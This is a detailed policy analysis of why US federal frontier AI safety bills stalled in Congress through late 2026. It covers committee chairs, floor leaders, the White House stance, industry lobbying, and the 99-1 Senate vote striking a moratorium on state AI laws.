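Committee chairs stopped most of the frontier AI bills, and chamber leaders have not brought the others to a vote. The table gives the status of the main bills in early December 2026, starting with the three that a committee approved, then those that never had a markup, and finally two that nobody has introduced.

| Bill | Introduced | Committee | Furthest stage | Who had to act next |
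|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3312, Thune–Klobuchar accountability bill | November 2023 | Senate Commerce | Approved July 2024, on the calendar that December, died with the Congress | Chuck Schumer, then majority leader |
| S. 4178, Future of AI Innovation Act | April 2024 | Senate Commerce | Approved July 2024, on the calendar that December, died with the Congress | Schumer, and the senators blocking a quick vote |
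| H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act | June 2026 | House Science | Approved 29 to 0 in June 2026 | Speaker Mike Johnson |
| S. 1993, No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | June 2023 | Senate Commerce | No markup; one senator blocked a fast-track request | Maria Cantwell, then chair |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | December 2024 | Senate Commerce | No markup; died two weeks later | Cantwell, then chair |
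| S. 2937, AI LEAD Act | September 2025 | Senate Judiciary | No markup | Chuck Grassley, chair |
| S. 2938, Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill | September 2025 | Senate Commerce | No markup | Ted Cruz, chair |
| S. 3952, new version of the Future of AI Innovation Act | February 2026 | Senate Commerce | No markup | Cruz |
| H.R. 9917, Lieu–Moran AI Kill Switch Act | July 2026 | House committee responsible for Homeland Security | No markup | That committee's chair |
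| H.R. 9925, FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | House Energy and Commerce, and House Science | No markup | Brett Guthrie, chair of Energy and Commerce |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | September 2026 | Sponsor tried to skip committee | One senator blocked a fast-track request | John Thune, majority leader |
| AI Safety Board bill (Warner) | September 2026 | Sponsor tried to skip committee | One senator blocked a fast-track request | Cruz or Thune |
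| Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar bill | Not introduced | None | Private talks, with no public text by mid-September | The three negotiators |
| SAFE AI Act | Not introduced | None | Draft text | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |

The bills that committees approved would have either written an office for voluntary testing into law or mainly regulated businesses that use AI. No committee has marked up any bill in the table that puts its main duties on frontier developers.

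### The 11 bills waiting in the House

Committee approval has not helped much either. The House Science Committee approved most of the 11 AI bills that Saxena counted in September at a single markup on June 25. *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, from the committee's Democrats, lists ten approvals that day. The eleventh is probably the USA Act (H.R. 9326), which the committee approved by voice vote on July 21, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Other committees also approved AI bills in July, including a tax bill that Ways and Means approved 40 to 0, so a broader count would be higher.

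H.R. 9363 is the only one of the 11 that would set up government testing of frontier models. The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9333) is the closest to it in subject. The Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act (H.R. 8893), sponsored by Valerie Foushee, deals with labels on AI-generated content. The CREATE AI Act (H.R. 2385) would make permanent a pilot program that gives researchers computing power and data. The NSF AI Education Act (H.R. 5351) and the LIFT AI Act (H.R. 5584) concern teaching. The others include the AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act (H.R. 9341), the READ AI Models Act (H.R. 6461), the Workforce for AI Trust Act (H.R. 9334) and the Data Infrastructure Energy Measurement and Standards Act (H.R. 9372).

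House Science had approved earlier versions of four of these bills, the CREATE AI, NSF AI Education, LIFT AI and Workforce for AI Trust acts, among nine AI bills in September 2024 (Axios, 2024). The Senate Commerce Committee had already approved the CREATE AI Act on July 31, along with nine other AI bills. That August, the law firm Mintz considered passage unlikely because so little time remained (*Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills*, 2024), and the bills died that winter. Hardly anyone campaigns against teaching schoolchildren about AI, so if bills like these can fail twice to reach the floor, a long wait is weak evidence that leaders object to a bill's content.

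Leaders can move quickly when a subject matters to them. On July 21 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved two bills to protect households from the electricity costs of AI data centers, one of which had passed its subcommittee 52 to 0, according to Legis1, a congressional news service. Eight weeks later the House passed a bill on data center electricity costs. By then the Science Committee's ten bills had waited almost twelve weeks for a floor vote. Electricity costs affect every voter, and the president had gotten AI companies to sign a pledge on them in March.

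The count of 11 could not change during the recess that followed. When the House returned in November, H.R. 9363 had not advanced, and the committee had probably not filed it with the House. Leaders could still bring that bill or any of the other ten to a vote under suspension of the rules before January 3. A vote on data guidelines or school programs would change the count, though those bills do not address frontier AI.

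### September 2026

Supporters of frontier AI rules had their best chance of a vote in September 2026, when the industry asked for oversight. Early that month, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, including the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, said publicly that they feared their companies' products threatened humanity. Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry must slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day, and Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, also backed a slowdown. Stanciuc quoted an interview in which Rahm Emanuel, President Obama's former chief of staff, said he had "never had an industry or a CEO ask for regulation".

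Newsday's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), an Associated Press report, says Thune talked to Klobuchar that night about a "path forward" for the bill they were writing. He told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the gravest threats without losing the AI race. On Sunday, Johnson warned against smothering innovation. On Monday, September 14, Trump called the danger a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) described this as a blow to the momentum for new rules.

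Hawley and Blumenthal nevertheless pressed congressional leaders for a vote on S. 2938, their year-old testing bill. "Congress cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer," they wrote in a letter that Solender reported on September 15.

In the remarks Roll Call reported that day, none of the leaders discussed S. 2938. Johnson said of the AI companies, "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down." Thune said he was still working with Klobuchar on a bill that took the "right approach", and that he would see "if it gets any traction". John Barrasso of Wyoming, the majority whip, who counts and gathers Republican votes, did not see "a solution to the point that it's going to have a vote". He mentioned the short time left before the recess and the party's other priorities. Several senators said Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in any depth at their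 weekly policy lunch that day.

House Democrats were meeting privately about AI that Tuesday, and Senator Bernie Sanders had invited colleagues to a briefing with researchers the next day. Other lawmakers sounded resigned. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed things Congress had failed to finish, such as a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

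On September 16, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill that The Express Tribune (2026), in *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, calls the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. The companies would control the switch, whereas the Lieu–Moran bill would let the government order shutdowns. Kennedy thought his was the only idea that could pass soon. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that AI legislation more generally "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably also in the lame-duck weeks between the election and the new Congress.

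Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked John Kennedy's AI "kill switch" bill by objecting. Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, called it the latest case of Congress trying and failing to advance AI legislation. Paul argued that Congress needed to understand AI regulation better before acting, according to Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, a column that sided with him.

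The House then left for a six-week recess that ran past Election Day. Johnson had signaled that it would not act on AI before leaving. The Senate stayed two weeks longer. By September 28, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was the one on electricity costs, which News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called "relatively toothless".

Warner made the last attempt on September 29, with a bill that did not yet have a number. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set binding technical standards. Frontier developers would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release and report security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger. In July Warner had introduced a softer bill, S. 5061, with a voluntary system for reporting incidents. Brian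 Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat and cosponsor, asked senators whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would put safety ahead of shareholders.

Cruz objected that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and he argued that Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". That last complaint was reasonable about a text that few senators could have read, but it fits S. 2938 badly, because the Senate had sent that bill to Cruz's committee exactly one year earlier and he had not held a markup.

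On the same day, Trump, Johnson and several Cabinet members had lunch at the White House with technology executives, including Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. When asked afterward why the companies could be trusted to regulate themselves, Trump said, "Because they're outstanding people." He and the executives signed a joint commitment that made every company responsible for developing its technology safely and included a statement that it might "make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" and said there would be no legislation.

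Schatz wanted the Senate to take up AI in the lame-duck session, or sooner if a catastrophe happened. By early December, neither chamber had voted on any bill in the table.

### The committee chairs

Cruz did more than any other member to keep frontier AI bills off the Senate floor. He blocked S. 1993 in 2023, helped keep the Future of AI Innovation Act out of must-pass legislation in 2024, and blocked Warner's bill in 2026. As chair, he decides whether S. 2938 and S. 3952 get a markup. He has cited concerns about lawsuits, censorship, and the power of a new board, but in each case he defended companies' freedom to build models without new federal duties.

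Cruz told Roll Call in mid-September that his committee was "working hard" on a possible AI markup and that the question was whether the parties could agree. The committee's top Democrat, Maria Cantwell, opposes a light-touch approach and wants strong federal standards with independent testing. Cruz wants federal law to override state laws, which Cantwell will not accept if the federal standard is too weak. That disagreement would explain why a large bill has stalled.

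A lack of agreement between the parties can't explain why S. 3952 has stalled. Cantwell is one of its two lead sponsors, it would keep testing voluntary, and the House Science Committee approved a similar measure with no votes against it. Cruz may be holding the bill to help win support for the larger one he is negotiating with Thune and Klobuchar. Chairs often do this, since adding a popular measure can help an unpopular one pass. Or he may still dislike the bill, as he did in 2024. In either case, the decision is his. Cantwell had given feedback on the larger bill in the past but was not part of the talks in September, which fits poorly with Cruz's call for a process involving "both sides".

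The case that the House chairs blocked these bills is weaker. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, got 29 bills through the Energy and Commerce Committee on July 21, two days before Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. Their bill was too late for that markup, and the August break, a short September session and the election recess followed. Guthrie could have taken it up in September, as Suhas Subramanyam, one of its sponsors, wanted, but two or three weeks of inaction on a bill that long would be normal for almost any subject. Obernolte also introduced the one frontier AI bill that fell mainly to the Science Committee, and its chair, Brian Babin, approved it a week later.

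### Johnson, Thune and the president

Once a bill leaves committee, the leaders are responsible for whether it gets a vote, and Johnson has been the clearest of them. Before the recess, he said the companies could police themselves, then sent members home. After the White House lunch, he promised only to "further deliberate". The Associated Press reported that he had largely deferred to the White House. He did not say that a particular bill lacked votes, though that would have been an easy explanation if it were true.

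Thune wrote an AI accountability bill in 2023 and was still defending his work on a new one the day after Trump's "hoax" post, which suggests he wasn't merely protecting the president. His problem seems to be the one Barrasso described, a bill without enough agreement behind it and a calendar full of other business. To reach 60 votes, Thune would need at least seven Democrats even if all 53 Republicans voted yes, and Paul and Cruz had just shown how hard it would be to hold the Republicans together.

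Trump's influence is apparent but hard to measure. He did not name a bill or threaten a veto in the September posts, but he calls the danger a hoax and is unlikely to sign a law meant to address it. House leaders therefore had little reason to make Republicans cast a difficult vote on such a bill five or six weeks before an election.

The president's opposition can't be the whole explanation, because Republicans failed to move even his own proposal. The White House sent Congress a blueprint for federal AI legislation in March 2026, and by August no such framework had left committee, according to The Sentinel's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026).

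The administration has also made a statute look less urgent by testing models itself. In June, Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That summer OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to selected partners for about two weeks while CAISI tested them, though a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted". Hawley wants a law so that such testing continues, and CAISI's recent instability supports his case, since its director, Chris Fall, left in July after three months.

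### Lobbying and election money

By late 2025 the AI industry had an unusually large election fund. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that may spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), had raised over $100 million and that Meta was starting its own groups. Leading the Future's backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that favors stronger AI safeguards. Leading the Future had raised at least five times that amount.

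The companies also lobby in person. Huang defended open-weight models in meetings with Cruz, Warner and Adam Schiff on Capitol Hill on July 28, and Altman met Cruz there the next day. More than 200 startups and investors formed a trade association in July to press for open AI systems and stronger competition rules.

None of this shows that money stopped a federal bill. Leading the Future set out to oppose state rules and elect friendly candidates. Committee records would look the same whether a member dropped an AI bill for fear of hostile ads or because they had lost interest. The timing also counts against a simple lobbying explanation, because Amodei, Altman and Musk publicly asked for oversight just before Johnson and Trump refused it.

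But asking for oversight commits a company to much less than supporting a particular bill does. The companies did not unite behind S. 2938 or the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic circulated its own bill a month later. Seventeen days after the three executives called for a slowdown, Amodei attended the White House lunch that produced a voluntary commitment, which Johnson then cited as evidence that the industry had its risks under control. Industry influence probably mattered most by giving leaders something to cite in place of a law.

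### Overlapping committees

Several committees have jurisdiction over frontier AI, and a chair who expects another committee to rewrite a bill has less reason to hold a markup on it. This delays bills but does not defeat them. H.R. 9363 also waited for a floor vote, even though it needed only one committee and had that committee's unanimous support.

Representative Ted Lieu has privately urged Democratic leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI once the party controls the House, Solender reported. A select committee is a temporary panel on one subject. Most can hold hearings and write reports but can't send a bill to the floor, so whether this one would help depends on its powers. Congress has already produced reports on AI. Lieu and Obernolte led a House task force in 2024 that published a long one. In the Senate, a working group under Schumer recommended spending at least $32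 billion over three years on AI and its safeguards, but the Associated Press found little follow-up.

The House has a better model from 2002, when it had a select committee combine several committees' proposals for a Department of Homeland Security into one bill. It passed the bill that July, about a month after creating the committee. A select committee on AI with the same authority could settle the jurisdiction problem, but existing chairs would have to give up some of their power over the subject, which they seldom do willingly.

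### Ways around the leaders

House members can use a discharge petition to force a vote that the Speaker will not schedule, as they did in this Congress. In November 2025, a petition on a bill to release the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein reached 218 signatures, after Johnson had resisted for months. The House then passed the bill 427 to 1.

None of the accounts of the September dispute mentions a discharge petition for an AI bill. The required wait of 30 legislative days left little time for one on the newest bills, since most of the FRONTIER Act's first four months fell in recesses. S. 2938 is a Senate bill, so a House petition could not apply to it, and nobody had introduced the SAFE AI Act. Obernolte and other Republican sponsors would also have had to defy their Speaker in an election season.

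The annual defense bill included some AI measures. In July, the House passed its version 216 to 212, with a provision to keep human commanders responsible for AI-driven uses of force and a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents, with whistleblower protections. These measures would apply to the Defense Department, not to AI developers. The nearest precedent for a testing measure is still the failed attempt to attach the Future of AI Innovation Act in 2024.

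That narrow House margin makes the defense bill a poor place for a disputed AI rule. If three of the 216 members who voted yes had voted no, the bill would have failed. Leaders with so few votes to spare would avoid any amendment that might lose them a handful, whatever they thought of it.

### What changes in January 2027

The bills still alive in the table expire on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them under Democratic chairs and leaders. Cantwell is in line to replace Cruz as chair of Senate Commerce, and Frank Pallone of New Jersey to replace Guthrie at House Energy and Commerce. A bill like S. 2938 would then go to a chair who wants independent testing. Jeffries would control the House schedule as Speaker, so Johnson could no longer keep a bill from the floor by declining to schedule it. In September, Jeffries pointed to Trahan's work as an example of what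 his party was doing on AI, so her revised FRONTIER Act should be an early candidate for a floor vote.

Democratic control doesn't guarantee a vote. In 2024 Cantwell chaired Commerce, Schumer set the Senate's floor schedule and Biden was president, but the Senate never took up the Future of AI Innovation Act. Republicans controlled the House that year, which gave Senate Democrats less reason to spend floor time on the bill. That reason wouldn't apply if Democrats controlled both chambers.

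Ending a filibuster will still take 60 votes, so Democrats, with 56 senators, will need four Republicans even if none of their own members defect. At least four Republicans who will still be in the Senate have sponsored a bill on frontier models or on testing them: Hawley, Kennedy, Todd Young and Jerry Moran. But they sponsored four different bills, and Kennedy's would leave companies in control of the switch. Persuading all four to accept Cantwell's terms would be much harder than their sponsorships suggest. Cruz and Paul will also still be able to block any fast-track request.

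Trump will be president until January 20, 2029, so even a majority willing to abolish the filibuster could do little on AI risk without his signature. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the new Congress to want heavier rules and sees the veto as a reason to settle for lighter ones. Democrats could instead offer the president something he wants, most likely a limit on state AI laws, though many Democrats oppose such a limit.

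Supporters of AI rules could also put them in a bill that a president would be reluctant to veto. In December 2020 Trump vetoed the annual defense bill, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, and Congress overrode him within ten days. But most members of both parties already wanted that bill, and an AI section would have to survive private negotiations before it had the same protection.

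## Why did the Senate vote 99 to 1 for state AI laws while federal AI bills got no vote?

A limit on state AI laws has come before the full Senate once. On July 1, 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from President Trump's budget bill. In the same Congress, neither chamber has held a roll call on any bill to regulate frontier AI. The way each result came about gives reason to doubt that senators prefer state rules to federal ones.

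### The moratorium and the vote of July 1, 2025

The House put the moratorium into H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which contained most of Trump's tax and spending program. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The bill included no federal rules to replace those laws.

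Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass the Senate by simple majority because it can't be filibustered. The Senate's Byrd Rule keeps provisions that mainly concern other policy out of such bills. Cruz's committee therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reports that the text added $500 million for AI infrastructure to a federal broadband program and let the Commerce Secretary withhold that money from states that regulated AI models.

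Senators disagreed about how much money was at risk. *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, from Sen. Maria Cantwell's office, warned that the Commerce Department could cancel the program's existing $42.45 billion in grants and reissue them with the AI condition attached. The new money was $500 million, or 1.2 percent of that sum. On June 27 the Senate parliamentarian let the provision stay in the bill if it plainly applied only to the new money, as Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reported.

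Seventeen Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states opposed the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn worried about Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI tools that copy an artist's voice without consent. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt laws on child safety and on a person's voice or likeness. The exemption would have covered only laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The Institute for Law & AI warned that this phrase would invite lawsuits without protecting the laws Blackburn cared about. The warning had some force, since a law written to stop AI voice copying burdens AI on purpose. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who supported the moratorium, thought the exemption made those laws safer.

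Blackburn backed out of the compromise with Cruz on Monday night and joined Cantwell on an amendment to strike the whole section. Cruz then withdrew the compromise. He spoke at 4:04 the next morning, voting started at 4:09, and the result came at 4:24 (Senate Daily Press Gallery, 2025). Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who also opposed the whole budget bill, cast the only vote against the amendment. Cruz voted to strike his own proposal (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). He said the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it, and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement".

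The Senate passed the budget bill 51 to 50 that day without the moratorium. The House accepted the Senate's text 218 to 214 on July 3, though its own version had included the moratorium.

### The defense bill, the executive order and the White House framework

Trump tried again to block state AI laws in November 2025, declaring that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI. He was ready to issue an executive order, but Republicans in Congress asked him to wait while they looked for a bill to which they could attach a moratorium, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. They chose the annual defense bill, then dropped the provision after objections from their own party and from a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, unions and faith leaders. Neither chamber held a roll call vote on it.

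Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, directing the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for broadband money set aside for purposes other than building networks, a condition much like the one the Senate had just struck.

Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An order can't repeal a statute, but the administration has still had some success against state laws. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. Tennessee legislators gutted a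 bill on frontier models after the White House intervened, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. Backers of a Missouri liability bill were warned that the state could lose $900 million in broadband funds.

MultiState also found that the administration was letting states adopt child protection rules for companion chatbots while it opposed California-style safety requirements. Blackburn had won her fight to protect children and artists, and the administration's main target became the frontier safety rules that the federal bills also address.

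On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws. Technology companies and venture capitalists praised the framework. Lawmakers in states with strong AI laws criticized it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026), and EPIC called it "light on protection". A 2026 commentary from WLF, a free-market legal foundation, concluded that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise even with the whole federal government behind it.

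### Preemption inside the safety bills

Jay Obernolte was already looking for such a compromise. According to the Institute for Law & AI, he spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that overrode state AI laws before he persuaded Lori Trahan. She wrote that the announcement of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to act.

Her allies objected before they saw any legislative text. In a May 21 letter published by Tech Oversight (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups that had counted on her support asked her to reject any deal that would preempt state laws.

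The draft of the Great American AI Act followed on June 4. For three years, Section 121 would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. DLA Piper noted that the draft defined development broadly, as anything a developer does or directs before deployment. A state could not have required safety tests before a model's release. It could still have regulated a landlord who used the model to screen tenants, and an injured person could have sued under the state's ordinary negligence law.

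A document from Trahan's office, described by Roll Call, listed the main state laws that would be replaced. They included a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, part of another California law on watermarking, and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Her office said that state attorneys general would help enforce the federal replacements, and that the federal government could do the job better.

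Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, replied that the draft turned a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". On June 16, a group of 203 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, asked Congress to remove the clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They feared that AI would change a great deal during three years in which they could not respond.

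The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, had a narrower clause. Section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in the three areas where the bill sets federal duties: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

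The word "new" could mean that existing state laws survive, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. The summary also gives no end date for the bar, while the June draft's bar would have ended after three years. Critics of preemption therefore got a narrower clause that might last much longer.

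On November 19, Trahan changed the clause to floor preemption, so that state laws more protective than the bill would stand. For example, if the federal bill required incident reports within 72 hours, a state's 24-hour deadline would survive, but a 15-day deadline would be preempted. A state law with a shorter deadline that covered fewer companies would be harder to classify, and Broadband Breakfast asked who would decide whether such a law was "more protective". Unless the statute gave a clear answer, judges would decide case by case.

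The change addresses Carson's complaint about a ceiling but removes most of what Obernolte had bargained for, which would help explain why he had not signed on.

| Proposal | State rules affected | Duration | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium (2025) | Nearly all laws regulating AI | 10 years | None |
| Senate version (June 2025) | The same, in states that wanted the new AI money | 10 years, or 5 in the failed compromise | None |
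| Executive order (December 2025) | None directly; lawsuits and loss of some broadband money | Until a president revokes it | None |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Laws specifically regulating model development | 3 years | Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | New developer duties in three areas | No end date in the summary | Similar duties, plus emergency orders |
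| Trahan's revision (November 2026) | Only rules weaker than the bill's | No end date announced | Similar duties, plus corrective orders |

### The case for one national rule

Sam Altman told Cruz in May 2025 that OpenAI could hardly comply with "50 different sets of regulation". Supporters of preemption also argue that a patchwork of state laws slows American companies in their race with China. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said the patchwork contained over 1,000 laws, but Reason counted nearly 100 in force and nearly 1,000 pending in legislatures.

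In November 2025, the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated that if Congress overrode state AI laws, the federal budget would be about $600 billion better off by the end of 2035 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). About $561 billion of that, or 94 percent, would be extra tax revenue. The economist, Trevor Wagener, reasoned that without state rules, companies would adopt AI faster and become more productive, and the government would collect more tax from the added income.

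The estimate therefore depends on how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity, and CCIA assumed values for both. If preemption sped up adoption only half as much as Wagener assumed, and revenue fell in proportion, the tax gain would be about $280 billion. Because the estimate covers only the federal budget, it also omits what people would lose from harms that state laws would have prevented. And because it concerns preemption of state AI laws in general, it is of very little use for judging Section 9(b), which would displace only a few laws that apply to a handful of companies.

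For frontier models, the industry has a better argument, which doesn't depend on the number of laws. A company trains a model once for the whole country, so a strict California rule on training affects users in Texas, who had no vote on it. Congress is the natural place to settle the question. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office made a version of this argument when it said the FRONTIER Act would create a uniform standard and prevent a patchwork.

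States reply that Congress has not settled the question. Blackburn told the Senate that Congress had failed to legislate on online privacy and deepfakes, while states had. Carson made the same point about two decades of technology policy. States can also answer the argument about compliance when their rules differ only in strictness, because a company can follow the strictest rule. If one state requires an incident report within 24 hours and another within 72, the company can report to both within 24. Compliance is impossible only when rules contradict each other, and supporters of preemption would have a much stronger case if they could point to several contradictions among the three frontier safety laws.

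Companies have also been failing to stop AI bills in individual states. The trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it.

### Did senators vote for AI rules?

The obvious explanation for the 99 votes is that senators want AI regulation and trust the states to write it. Most of the public also wants regulation. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 65 percent of Americans, and 53 percent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

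The senators who led the fight defended particular kinds of state rules. Cantwell mentioned robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars in her statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Blackburn talked about children, musicians and broadcasters. California and New York had not yet enacted the first two frontier safety laws. A senator could vote to protect the ELVIS Act without having a view on whether states should audit developers such as OpenAI.

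The 99 also included senators who wanted the moratorium. Cruz had written it, and Blackburn had accepted a five-year version two days earlier. The vote is good evidence that Blackburn and Cantwell valued the state laws they named, but much weaker evidence about the other 97.

### Did they vote for the states, whatever the subject?

Some senators may just have objected to the federal government overriding states. Rand Paul opposed the moratorium as federal overreach, according to Reason. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders led the Republican governors who fought it.

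But most members don't hold this principle consistently. In *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), Blackburn asked for "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy. She objected to overriding the states before Congress had passed such laws. In 2026 she released what MultiState called the first legislative text for a federal AI framework. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said after the vote that "we're gonna have to have state preemption in the end".

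The American Data Privacy and Protection Act is a better test because it offered defenders of state laws something in return. It would have overridden most state privacy laws, but it would also have limited the personal data that companies collect and given people rights over that data. In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it 53 to 2, so nearly every member, in both parties, was willing to override state laws for a national standard. Both no votes came from California Democrats, whose state had the strictest privacy law.

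The bill never reached the House floor. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also a California Democrat, said that it did not guarantee the protections Californians already had. Cantwell, who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement was too weak. The bill kept its committee majority despite preemption, but preemption lost it the support of Pelosi, who controlled the House schedule and whose state had the most to lose.

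The FRONTIER Act will face the same problem, because California, New York and Illinois send many Democrats to Congress, including Hakeem Jeffries, the next Speaker. Trahan's floor would remove the objection that stopped Pelosi. But preemption can't be the only obstacle to AI bills, since H.R. 9363, the voluntary testing bill, passed committee 29 to 0 without a general override of state AI laws and still got no vote in the full House.

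### Blocking a change is easier than making a law

Opponents of the moratorium on state AI laws needed to win only once, in one chamber. A federal bill like S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, has to get through committee, win 60 votes in the Senate, pass the House and be signed by the president. That difference would produce the same two results even if senators had no preference between state and federal rules.

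Preemption has faced the same obstacles as the safety bills. Its supporters failed to pass it in the budget bill and the defense bill, and then could not get the White House framework through committee. The 99 to 1 vote and the lack of floor votes on the safety bills both left federal law unchanged.

This explains who won, but not the margin. Striking the moratorium took a majority, because an amendment fails on a tie, as several did that morning at 50 to 50. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to strike it, they needed four Republicans. Blackburn and Susan Collins of Maine cosponsored the amendment, and Paul, Hawley and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin had spoken against the moratorium. Those five were enough for a narrow win if they all voted to strike it. Even so, Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, who opposed the moratorium, said that only hours before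 the vote it had looked as if the moratorium might survive.

Once the deal collapsed, Republicans who had been ready to accept it gained nothing by voting to keep the section. They would have lost anyway, and their governors and the parents of children harmed online could have held the vote against them. A fairly close contest became nearly unanimous within a few hours, with no sign that many senators had changed their minds about state AI laws.

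### Who could force a roll call

Blackburn could force a vote on her amendment because senators can keep offering amendments to a reconciliation bill after debate time runs out, and the majority leader can't refuse to put them to a vote. The amendment session on this bill lasted 27 hours. Chuck Schumer, who led the Democratic minority, promised to use the procedure to offer amendments "again and again and again, to put Republicans on the record", CFO Dive reported.

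As chair of the Commerce Committee, Cruz put the moratorium into the budget bill, but he lost control of it because another senator could force the whole Senate to vote on it. As chair, he has also kept S. 2938 from a markup. Because S. 2938 is an ordinary bill, Hawley and Blumenthal have no equivalent way to get it out of his committee.

The defense bill of late 2025 supports this explanation best. As in July, backers sought a provision to limit state AI laws, and many of the same groups opposed it. But the procedure that had forced a roll call in July did not apply, so leaders could remove the provision privately and no senator had to take a position.

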